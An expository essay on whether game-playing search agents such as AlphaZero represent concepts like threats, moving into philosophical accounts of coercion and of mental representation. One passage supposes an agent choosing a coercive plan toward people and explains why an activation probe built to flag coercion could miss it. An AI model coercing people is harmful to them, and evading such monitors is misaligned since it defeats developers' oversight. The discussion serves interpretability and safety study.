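# Whether search-based agents represent strategic concepts or only their consequences

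## How a search-based agent chooses a move

A search-based agent is a computer program that scores possible futures with an evaluation function and takes the action that leads to the best one. Chess engines are a familiar example. People describe their play in strategic terms, saying that an engine threatens a piece, sets a trap or defends against mate. It is unclear whether anything inside the program corresponds to those terms, and even one position from beginners' chess raises the question.

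White and Black each move the pawn in front of their king two squares. White brings a bishop to c4, Black brings a knight to c6, and White moves the queen to h5. The queen and bishop now both attack the pawn on f7, which only Black's king protects. If Black does nothing about this, the queen takes the pawn and gives checkmate, because the king has no safe square and cannot capture the queen while the bishop guards it. Black can respond by moving a pawn to g6, which attacks the queen and blocks its path to f7. Moving the other knight to f6 also attacks the queen and looks natural, but it loses at once to the capture on f7.

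Any competent engine finds a defence here and avoids the knight move. A person who did the same would explain that White was threatening mate. Does the engine represent the concept of a threat, or does it only score what follows each move?

### The search tree and minimax

A position consists of the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts that the board does not show, such as whether a king may still castle. Each legal move turns one position into another. A search tree contains every legal move from the current position, every reply to those moves, every reply to those replies, and so on. If each position allows w legal moves, the tree has w^d positions after d moves. With 30 moves per position, that makes 810,000 positions after four moves, two by each side.

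Engines cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so they stop partway and apply an evaluation function, which scores how good the position is for the agent. A crude one for chess adds up the values of the agent's pieces (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and subtracts the opponent's total. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the idea of combining search with evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined the two.

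Minimax is search that assumes the opponent always picks the reply worst for the agent. It works backwards from the far end of the tree. Write V(s) for the value of position s to the agent:

- where the search stops, V(s) is the evaluation of s, or the actual result if the game has ended there;
- where the agent is to move, V(s) is the largest value among the positions one move on;
- where the opponent is to move, V(s) is the smallest of those values.

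In a small example of Plaat's, the agent has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to one move lead to positions worth 3 and 6, so the opponent can hold the agent to 3. The search then finds that one reply to the other move is worth 2. It can skip the last reply, because the opponent can already hold the agent to 2 or less, and the agent has a move worth 3. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, doesn't change the result. In the best case, it reduces the number of end positions the search evaluates to roughly the square root, from a million to about a thousand, so an engine can look twice as deep for the same effort.

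After Black's knight move, White has dozens of legal replies. Most do Black no harm, but one is mate, so the smallest value among them is that of a lost game, and the knight move receives that value. The pawn move to g6 allows no mate, so it keeps an ordinary value, and Black's highest-valued move is g6 or some other defence. The engine has avoided the mate by applying the rules and comparing numbers. Nothing in the procedure is specific to threats, and the same few lines would play checkers with other rules and another evaluation function.

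### Monte Carlo tree search

Plain minimax examines every move to a fixed depth. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, instead samples moves, runs more simulations on those that look promising, and plays the most visited one. *M2-PALE* (2026), a framework for explaining programs that mix the two methods, divides each simulation into four steps. The program first follows the tree down to a position worth extending (selection), then adds a new position below it (expansion). Next, it plays random moves from there to the end of the game. Finally, it carries the result back up the tree, updating the visit count and reward record of every position on the path.

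Instead of playing games out at random, DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluates positions with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each move. The value output is a predicted result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. As it descends the tree, the search favours moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a high average value. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, updates every move along the path by adding one visit and including the new value in the move's average.

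The knight move also does badly here, but for a different reason. Suppose the network evaluates the position after it at 0.1 for Black. The next simulation through the knight move happens to try the capture on f7, reaches checkmate, and returns −1, a score that comes from the rules rather than the network. That capture now has the best possible average for White, so later simulations through the knight move mostly repeat it. After three simulations that end in this checkmate, the knight move's average is (0.1 − 3)/4, or −0.725, and the search uses its remaining simulations on other moves.

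The difference between averaging and taking the minimum matters in practice because networks make errors. Minimax tends to carry the largest errors to the root of the tree, since a maximum or minimum selects extreme values. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions lets such errors cancel. With both methods, though, a threat appears as a low number attached to a move.

### What self-play training puts into the network

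The search explains only part of AlphaZero's play, because the network guides it. Silver and colleagues reported that in chess AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, searched 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games in their match. To play this well while examining so few positions, AlphaZero has to choose the right ones, and it does so using what the network has learned.

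That network's input is a stack of 119 board-sized grids. They record where every kind of piece stands now and stood in the seven preceding positions, whether positions have repeated, whose turn it is, who may still castle, and two move counters. No grid marks attacked pieces or threats.

Training starts from random settings of the network's adjustable numbers. The program plays against itself, running 800 simulations for each move, and it stores every position with two further items: the proportions in which the search divided its visits among the moves, written π, and the final result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

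l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the value output, p the policy output and θ the adjustable numbers. The first term grows when the predicted result misses the actual one. The second shrinks as the policy comes to match the search's visits, and the last keeps the adjustable numbers small. If the search in the position above had spent 600 of its 800 simulations on the pawn move, 160 on a queen move that guards f7 and 40 on everything else, training would push the policy towards 75%, 20% and 5%. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better targets. AlphaZero's chess training ran through 44 million games in this way.

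Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, works the same way, and most research on look-ahead inside chess networks uses it because anyone can download it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's policy learns from the visit counts at the root of the search, and its value output learns from the final result. In effect, training repeatedly distills the play of the network with search into the network alone. For *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a new network for Leela on stored games from an earlier self-play run instead of generating new ones, but they kept the same two targets.

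People supply the rules, the layout of the grids and the training method, but no human label such as "threat" enters training. Conventional engines, by contrast, for decades evaluated a position by multiplying hand-written features by weights and adding up the results. Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played, had a group of features that its programmers had named "threats". According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), these included undefended pieces and pawns that could safely advance to attack something more valuable. Stockfish 8 therefore represented the concept, at least in part, because its programmers wrote it in. (Stockfish has since moved to a neural network for its evaluation.) Any such concept in AlphaZero or Leela must have formed during training.

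The policy output has to approximate, in a single pass through the network, what the search found in hundreds of simulations. When Monroe and colleagues switched off the search and let their network play whichever move its policy ranked highest, it solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. The network has therefore absorbed much of what search would otherwise have to find. The score does not show what form that knowledge takes, or whether any of it is organised around threats.

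### Activations and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. The main body of the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers, each producing 8 × 8 × 256 (16,384) activations, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a human-defined concept from these activations. The researcher first writes a short program that labels positions. One label that McGrath and colleagues used fits the position above exactly. It is true if the opponent, given the turn, could give mate in one move. They ran positions from human games through the network, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and fitted a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicted the label. Then they tested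 the probe on positions they had not used to fit it.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the mate from the placement of the pieces, and its success would not be evidence about the network. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on the input grids, to measure how much the network's computation had added. Even a well-made probe detects only a correlation, so it may be detecting some other quantity in the network that rises and falls with mate threats.

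### Two answers

One view is that concepts are compressed knowledge, and that a strong player has to form them. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store an evaluation of each, and nearly every position it meets after the opening is new to it. It can predict results and good moves only by detecting features that many positions share and that have similar consequences in all of them. An impending mate is such a feature. It can arise anywhere on the board, from a queen, a rook or a knight, and in each case most legal moves lose. A network trained to predict well with limited capacity should come to compute something that marks those cases, even if no one has given it a label for them. People presumably formed the concept for a similar reason, since they had to play well with little time and memory.

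The rival answer is that an engine needs only the scores assigned to outcomes, and that the concept belongs to the observer. Minimax plays the position above perfectly using only the rules and a crude count of the pieces. An observer notices that one white reply would end the game and that all but a few of Black's moves permit it, and calls this pattern a "threat". The word is an accurate and useful description of the tree, but the engine doesn't need it, and the scores alone predict the engine's moves just as well. A defender of this view can extend it to networks. Many narrow regularities about particular pieces on particular squares might produce good play without any shared representation behind them, and a probe that adds up those regularities would then be constructing a concept that is absent from the network.

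A single program may also represent strategic concepts in one part and only their consequences in another. McGrath and colleagues point out that Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out whatever its search is sure to find, because the search will supply that information before the engine moves. AlphaZero's simulations can stop partway through an exchange of pieces, so its network has to encode at least a little look-ahead. Where a program relies on search, "only scores" describes the mechanism almost literally. The dispute is hardest to settle for the network, because nobody explicitly programmed how it evaluates positions.

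Whether an agent represents strategic concepts affects how developers can oversee agents that deal with people. A developer who wants a warning before an agent coerces someone might train a probe on examples of coercion and raise an alarm whenever the agent's activations match. This works only if the agent has a concept of coercion, or at least something that reliably accompanies coercion. But an agent might choose a coercive plan the way minimax chooses the pawn move to g6, because that branch of the tree has the best score. The probe would then have nothing to detect, however harmful the plan, and the developer would have to examine the outcomes the agent is comparing and how they would affect the people involved.

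## What a threat is in a game and what coercion is between people

When White's queen and bishop threaten mate, White will win next move unless Black prevents it. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint makes a different kind of threat, because he wants something from the victim and would rather get it without shooting. Evidence about chess engines applies directly to the first kind, but how far it applies to the second depends on what the two have in common.

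### Board threats

A board threat is a gain a player could make next if the opponent did nothing about it. To measure one, take a position where the opponent is to move and compare what happens if the opponent passes with what happens after the opponent's best reply. If V is the value to the player, assuming good play afterwards, then

size of the threat = V(opponent passes) − V(opponent's best reply)

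Suppose a player attacks an undefended queen. Counting in pawns, the player would be at +9 after taking the queen if the opponent passed, but at +0.3 if the opponent moved it to safety, so the threat is worth 9 − 0.3 = 8.7. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, White's mate threat in the beginners' position is worth about 1, because Black would lose by passing but can keep the game roughly level by moving the pawn to g6.

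Go allows passing but chess does not, so the first term is hypothetical in chess, although many chess engines approximate it with a shortcut called null-move search. In both games a pass usually wastes a turn, so even a quiet position gives a small positive number, and a researcher who wants to label positions "threat" or "no threat" has to choose a cut-off. The number can also be negative, because in some chess endings every legal move leaves the player worse off than passing would.

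The formula measures what a reply can save, which may be less than what the player is about to gain. Suppose a knight attacks a queen and a rook, and the opponent can rescue only the queen. The opponent loses 9 points by passing and 5 with the best reply, so the threat's size is 4. If no reply helped, the size would be zero, even though the player was about to win a queen.

The calculation uses only values, so its answer is the same if White put the queen on h5 by accident or if neither player has noticed the mate. White also demands nothing from Black, and would be happiest if Black ignored the threat.

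### Coercive threats

Suppose a target has 10. An extorter demands 6 and threatens to destroy everything the target has if it refuses. If the target pays, it keeps 4 and the extorter gains 6. If the target refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, the target has 0 and the extorter loses 1.

Once the target has refused, the extorter would gain nothing and lose 1 by destroying the property, so the extorter would do better to walk away. A target who sees this will refuse and keep all 10. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, made this problem central to his definition of a threat. In his usage, someone who makes a threat declares that, if the other party acts a certain way, they will do something they would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. The threat therefore needs a commitment behind it, real or faked. The threatener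 may stake a reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, hand the decision to an agent who is paid to carry it out, or, like a driver going too fast to stop, remove the option of backing down. In the example, the commitment holds if the extorter would lose more than 1 by backing down.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling points out that a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and if the other driver believes the threat and gives way, neither car is damaged. The threatener's own loss matters when the target might refuse anyway, through error or stubbornness. If that happens with probability q, the extorter's expected gain is 6(1 − q) − q, which is positive when q is below 6/7. If destruction reduced the extorter's payoff by 60 instead of 1, the threat would be worth making only when q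 was below 1/11.

Schelling was interested in how threats work, while philosophers have mostly asked when a threat amounts to coercion, since coercion can excuse what the victim does and invalidate the victim's consent. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Force acts on the body, as when guards lock someone in a cell, whereas threats act through the victim's own choice. Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion", which still frames the debate, deals only with threats. A course handout on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), gives his conditions for when a threatener coerces a target into not doing some act, such as keeping the money.

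| Nozick's condition | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1. The threatener threatens to bring about a consequence if the target does the act, and knows this | The threatener's knowledge |
| 2. The threatened consequence makes the act substantially less attractive to the target | The target's preferences |
| 3. Part of the threatener's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes the act worse for the target | The threatener's intentions |
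| 4. The target does not do the act | Behaviour only |
| 5. Part of the target's reason is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely | The target's beliefs and reasons |
| 6. The target knows that the threatener has made the threat | The target's beliefs |
| 7. The target would be worse off after doing the act and suffering the consequence | The target's interests |

Several of these conditions handle counterexamples. Suppose someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning to shoot, but the listener takes it as a warning about a loose rock overhead and stands still. Condition 6 excludes this case because the listener stopped out of caution and was not coerced. Condition 5 excludes a person who gives in only to avoid upsetting the threatener. Condition 3 does not require the threatener to want compliance, because a robber who has bet a friend that the victim will refuse can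 still coerce the victim. Condition 7 excludes a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker says another word. This does not coerce the speaker into silence, because continuing to talk would only be pointless.

Under conditions 4 and 5, an attempt counts as coercion only if it succeeds. Most philosophers agree with Nozick about this, according to Kiener, but others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. Failed attempts also matter to anyone trying to stop an agent from coercing people, so it helps to reserve "coercive threat" for the attempt, meaning a conditional commitment to harm someone unless they comply, made in order to change what they do. Condition 6 also excludes implicit extortion, in which the extorter announces nothing and punishes refusals until the target learns to comply.

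### Warnings and manipulation

Schelling reserves the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would have reason to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them. If she says she will shoot, that is normally a threat.

Nozick distinguished threats from warnings by the speaker's motives, and his test sometimes gives a different answer from Schelling's. *Coercion*, a handout on Nozick, discusses an employer who announces that the business will close if its workers vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing in order to sway the vote, the announcement is a threat by both tests. If the employer would close anyway and says so only to inform the workers, it is a warning by both. If the employer does not care either way and makes the announcement to deter the workers from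 voting for a union, it is a threat by Nozick's test. Whether it is one by Schelling's is unclear, since the employer has no preference to overcome. The handout marks as disputed the case of an employer who would rather close but makes the announcement as a deterrent. That employer makes the announcement to put pressure on the workers but does not choose the closure for that purpose.

A threat on the board fits neither description of a coercive threat, because White would gain by playing the mate and did not choose it as a punishment. Schelling's "warning" comes closest, but a warning only works if the other side receives it, and White would rather Black didn't notice the mate.

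Manipulation differs from both. The term has no agreed definition, but a useful one is influence that gets someone to act by distorting their beliefs or exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, without giving them a better reason to act. A coercer changes what will happen if the target refuses and needs the target to understand this, whereas a manipulator usually needs the target not to understand what is going on. Suppose a stranger invents a story about an approaching fire and charges the target 6 to move the property to safety. The target believes that refusing leads to 0 and paying leads to 4, as in the extortion case, but refusing would really have left 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that giving someone a false warning may violate their autonomy but seems different from coercing them. A bluffed threat is both coercion and manipulation, because the target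 gives in to a punishment that the threatener would never have carried out.

### Offers and the baseline

A seller offers goods worth 8 to the same target for a price of 6. The target ends up with 10 − 6 + 8 = 12 after buying and 10 after refusing. The target does better by paying in both cases, by 2 in the sale and by 4 in the extortion. The seller and the extorter also prefer payment to refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, points out that extortion therefore has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade. The consequences of paying and refusing are not enough to distinguish the extorter from the seller.

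The obvious difference is that the target had 10 before either proposal. Extortion lowers the target's best available outcome from 10 to 4, and the sale raises it from 10 to 12. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out a similar test, which compares the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, the situation the target would otherwise have been in. The proposal is a threat if that outcome falls below the baseline and an offer if it doesn't. Refusing the extorter leaves the target with 0, which is below the baseline of 10, while refusing the seller leaves the target at 10.

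Everything then depends on where the baseline is, and a different baseline reverses the verdict without any change in the payoffs.

| Situation | If the target refuses | If the target pays | Baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter would otherwise have stayed away | 0 | 4 | 10 | Threat |
| Extorter was going to destroy the property anyway | 0 | 4 | 0 | Offer |
| Seller owns the goods | 10 | 12 | 10 | Offer |
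| Goods already belong to the target, and the "seller" is withholding them | 10 | 12 | 18 | Threat |

The second row looks wrong, and it has the same structure as a case of Nozick's. A slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat, the answer most people want here.

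Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences count when the baselines differ, they should count everywhere. But workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on that view an employer who proposes to fire idle staff is coercing them. Alan Wertheimer tied the baseline to what the recipient is entitled to, often a matter of rights, and added that coercion requires the recipient to have no reasonable choice except to give in. This handles the slave case well but makes lawful coercion hard to describe. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who tells someone to drop a gun or be shot. The threat is legitimate, but critics of moralised definitions insist that it is still coercive.

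Baselines drawn from what usually happens can misclassify ordinary commerce too. A companion handout, *Coercion* (2026), reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet has only made them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman asked instead what the recipient could have had without the proposer's interference. If an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, and has also stopped anyone there from building a boat, Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive.

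### Christiano's criterion

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested a test that avoids asking what is normal or right. You are worse off if other people expect you to pay extorters, but better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. An extorter who expects refusal has no reason to make a threat, so the target keeps 10, but one who expects payment will make the threat and leave the target with 4. A seller who expects refusal goes elsewhere, leaving the target with 10 instead of 12. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes the same asymmetry. Giving in attracts more extortion, so the target may ultimately lose well over 6 by paying, whereas a reputation for fair dealing attracts more trade.

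The test still relies on a situation that did not happen. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online essay, doubts that anyone can identify the relevant default from the payoffs. Once someone has made the threat, the world without it is no longer available, and the essay questions what makes that world special among all the others that didn't happen. Christiano also has to ask about something that didn't happen, namely what others would have done if they had expected something different. He accepts that such counterfactuals are subtle and that the categories have unclear boundaries.

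An extorter who enjoys destruction is a harder case for the test. If wrecking the property gave the extorter a small benefit, the extorter would wreck it whether or not anyone expected payment. A target with a reputation for paying would end up with 4 and one without it would end up with 0, so the test would classify the extortion as trade. A commenter on the essay noted that agents might have an incentive to make themselves sadistic so that their threats would pass as offers. The commenter replied that such agents wouldn't have changed themselves if they hadn't expected people to respond to incentives, but this doesn't address an agent that was always sadistic.

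Some things that few people would call extortion also meet the test. Another commenter recalls that nineteenth-century railways made third-class benches uncomfortable to push passengers into second class. Third-class passengers would have travelled in more comfort if the companies had not expected people to pay to avoid the benches. Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency raise a similar difficulty. A complete egoist would be better off if lawmakers expected him to ignore the penalty and so never created it, yet the average person gains from such laws. Christiano's criterion is more convincing as advice about which proposals to resist than as a definition of coercion, although it explains why resisting extortion and accepting trade can both be part of one sensible policy.

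### Why two-player zero-sum games have no coercive threats

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses. Schelling's standard example is chess, and he says deterrence requires some common interest as well as conflict. The common interest can be just a shared wish to avoid disaster. The extorter and the target share that wish, since both prefer payment (6 and 4) to destruction (−1 and 0). Two chess players have no common interest in the game, because they never both prefer one result to another.

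Coercive threats cannot work in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose the opponent is choosing between moves A and B, and the agent's best reply is worth +1 to the agent after A and +3 after B. The opponent will choose A. To force B, the agent would have to commit to a reply that makes A worse for the opponent than B, which means a reply worth more than +3 to the agent. No such reply exists, because the agent's best reply to A is worth only +1. The agent could commit to a reply that hurts itself, but that would make A more attractive, since a reply worth −2 to the agent is worth +2 to the opponent.

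Threatening the best reply does not help either, because a competent opponent already assumes that the agent will play it. Minimax is built on the same assumption.

The argument extends from single moves to whole plans. If a player could bind itself to a complete plan p in advance, and the opponent then chose the best answer q, the player could secure at most

max over p of min over q of u(p, q)

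where u is the player's result. In games like chess and Go, with no chance and no hidden information, this equals the minimax value V that the player can already secure by choosing one move at a time. Commitment adds nothing. In the extortion example it takes the extorter from 0 to 6.

The result depends on the opponent understanding the position. A weaker player may retreat from an attack that would have failed, and people reasonably call that intimidation. But the retreat comes from a mistake about the position, which makes it more like manipulation than coercion. The result also depends on there being only two players. With three, a threatener and a target can both lose while the third player gains, so a punishment that hurts the threatener can also hurt the target. Finally, the players must have no way to affect each other's interests outside the game. Schelling notes that if a player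 can threaten outside damage or offer a bribe, the relationship is no longer one of pure conflict. A human grandmaster could blackmail an opponent into losing, but AlphaZero, trained only on wins, draws and losses, has no such option.

### What chess and Go can reveal about coercion

Experiments on these games can still test whether a network represents hypotheticals, which coercion requires. An extorter has to consider what will happen if the target refuses, and a chess player has to consider what will happen if the opponent does nothing. If a network trained only on game results learns to represent the chess player's hypothetical, it becomes more plausible that a network trained on negotiations would represent the extorter's. But failing to find coercion in a chess network would not be evidence about whether networks can learn the concept, because the concept has no use in chess.

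A detector built for board threats would not carry over to coercion, as the formula from the start of this section shows. Here the target's refusal counts as the pass, and payment counts as the target's best reply. The extorter gets −1 from a refusal and 6 from payment, so the "size" of the threat is −1 − 6 = −7. A board threat has a positive size because the player profits when the other side ignores it, but the extorter loses when the target refuses. The seller's number is also negative. If the goods cost the seller 3, the seller gets 0 from a refusal and 3 from a sale, which gives 0 − 3 = −3.

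Distinguishing an extorter from a seller requires knowing what the target would have had if the agent had stayed away, which neither one's calculation includes. A chess network doesn't need to track this, because its opponent's prospects are always its own with the sign reversed, and one value output covers both players. An agent that extorts people has to predict their gains and losses separately from its own, and no amount of chess or Go would train it to do that.

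## What it takes to have a concept

The definitions of board threats and coercive threats describe what happens between players but do not specify what must happen inside an agent for it to have either concept. Philosophers have long used chess computers to argue about this, and one held that an opponent does not need to look inside the machine at all.

### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature to trace electrical signals through the machine. This would work in principle but take impractically long, so people mostly reserve it for breakdowns, such as a flooded computer. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational player,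 ascribes goals and information to it, and works out the best move given those goals and that information.

In the beginners' position, where White's queen and bishop attack f7, someone taking the design stance would have to work through the engine's search by hand to predict its move. With the intentional stance, they could assume that the engine wants to avoid losing and knows that White can mate on f7, and predict within seconds that it will prevent the mate. This prediction fails if the engine has a bug. Dennett called such predictions precarious, but he thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict any other way.

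Dennett considered lingering doubts about whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs and desires "misplaced", because his definition of an intentional system requires only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Whether they call what they ascribe beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", they will predict the same moves. The choice of stance is practical, so one person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

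Dennett later presented this as a kind of realism. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an online essay about his later work, quotes him as calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that people can confirm only by checking how well the predictive strategy works. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are real because they are good abstractions. He contrasted these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use. By this standard, an engine's concept of a threat is real if ascribing it to the engine is useful enough.

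### The queen remark and Cummins's reply

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with a story of Dennett's. The designer of a chess program told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Bringing the queen out early is usually a mistake, because the opponent can attack it while developing other pieces, and the designer said that you could usually chase that program's queen around the board. The remark predicted the program's play well, even though nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

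Cummins agreed that such descriptions are useful, but he asked what they describe in the system. His answer was inexplicit information, which a system carries without having any internal item with that content.

He first set aside a case he found boring, in which a program has a rule to deploy whichever piece currently has the highest rating. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the running system constructs the goal of deploying the queen, even though the program never mentions queens. Whether a system has a concept depends on what it represents while it runs, so the absence of the word "threat" from an engine's source code is little evidence that the engine lacks the concept.

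Control-implicit information comes from the order in which a program does things. Cummins imagines a fault-finding system that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although nothing in its memory records this. In his chess example, a program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. Its standard for acceptable moves favors aggression, which suits the later stages of a game. Few opening moves are aggressive enough, so the program turns to the queen too soon. A threat could be implicit in the same way. Suppose an engine tests what would happen if it passed, and searches more deeply whenever passing would lose at once. During the deeper search it has the information that the opponent threatens something, because it could not otherwise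 have reached that step in the program.

Domain-implicit information lies partly in the environment. Directions made up of left turns, right turns and house counts can lead a driver to Cummins's house without stating where it is, and the driver can find out only by following them on the road or on a detailed map. Similarly, a chess program may use weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond in a way that forces it to bring out its queen to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out early is then really the opponent's goal. Threats could arise in a similar way. A hypothetical program that scores points for placing pieces near the enemy king would make many mate threats, because pieces near a king often threaten mate. If the rules changed so that checkmate no longer won, the program would still crowd the king, even though this would no longer help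 it win.

A program can also execute a rule without representing it. For example, a chess program might contain the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. The programmer presumably believed this was good advice, but according to Cummins the program no more believes it than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when pulled. The program does represent the position and the fact that the game has just begun. If the instruction were instead to consider only moves that prevent mate whenever the opponent could mate next, the program would not represent that rule either. But to apply it, the program would have to work out whether the opponent could mate and hold the answer at least briefly. It may therefore represent a particular threat without representing anything general about threats.

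The same distinction applies to a network's connection weights and its activations. Chandler (2000) notes in *On Being Inexplicit* that many people want to exclude connection weights from explicit representation, on the grounds that the information in them cannot enter into further reasoning. Activations are better candidates for explicit representation because they change with each position and later layers compute with them.

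Cummins gives three conditions for explicit knowledge or belief. A representation must exist in the system at run time, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to revision by evidence. Suppose an engine stores the item "White threatens mate on f7". To meet the second condition, the engine must be able to combine this item with other information. The item supports the pawn move when combined with the fact that a pawn on g6 blocks the queen, but supports ignoring the threat when combined with the fact that Black can mate first. To meet the third, the engine must drop the item if further search finds a safe square for the king. A minimax score comes close to meeting all three conditions, since the engine computes it during the game, compares it with other scores and changes it after deeper search. But the score's content is that the knight move loses, not that White threatens mate.

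An example from appliance repair shows why it matters that information is available as a premise. An expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice who believes that an unplugged appliance won't start has to infer what to do, which is slower, but can also use the belief to work out how to stop an appliance from starting. Likewise, a program with the rule "if your queen is attacked, move it" can only use it to defend. A program that represents the fact that players will lose their queen if they ignore an attack on it could also use that fact to attack.

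Chandler instead reads the queen remark as ascribing a tacit desire. On this account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about, even if no internal state represents it. Chandler's other example is a fungus that strangles roundworms because it "wants" to eat them. This reading fits the queen remark badly, because the queen's early deployment is an accident in Cummins's stories about control and environment. It fits threats better, because self-play training strengthens whatever wins games, and threats help to win them. But even a fungus meets this standard, so meeting it doesn't show whether AlphaZero has a concept.

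### Stricter standards for neural networks

Cummins's conditions are easiest to check in a program whose data structures people can read. A network's activations come without labels, so researchers need a procedure to determine what they represent. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes one for language models. On Harding's account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property.

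Information is the easiest criterion to measure. For activations h and a property Z,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. If half of a set of chess positions contain a mate threat, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A probe that is always 90% sure of its answer, and right 90% of the time, leaves 0.47 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 0.53 bits about mate threats, and a better probe might extract more.

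To test for use, Harding would alter the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, leave other properties as they were, and check whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the alteration moves both to 50%, the model was using information about whether the subject is singular. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it still distinguishes singular from plural, and the alteration has damaged something else. In the beginners' position, erasing the mate threat should make a network more likely to move the knight to f6. If it starts giving away its queen instead, the experiment doesn't show whether the network was using information about the threat.

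Harding includes misrepresentation because a representation should help explain failures as well as successes. If a network plays the losing knight move, its activations may represent White as having no mate. To test this, a researcher would change those activations to represent the mate and see whether the network then defends against it. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's influential definition, information alone leaves no room for such errors, because a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024).

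Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this criterion because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them, while a fully accurate map misleads a driver who holds the compass the wrong way round. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, when a map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Yetman's own conditions are that an internal state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. The last condition excludes incidental information, such as what a map reveals about the printer's inks, which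 has no effect on a driver's route.

Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that some of them function much as concepts do, by bringing varied appearances of a thing under one representation. Its main example is a pattern of activations for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The pattern responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz add that representations can be right or wrong, because training gives them a function. By these standards, a chess network's representation of mate threats should respond alike to threats from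 queens, rooks and knights, but not to harmless checks. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that such representations coexist with memorised fragments and shallow rules, so it is better to ask which mechanism produces a particular output than whether a whole model understands.

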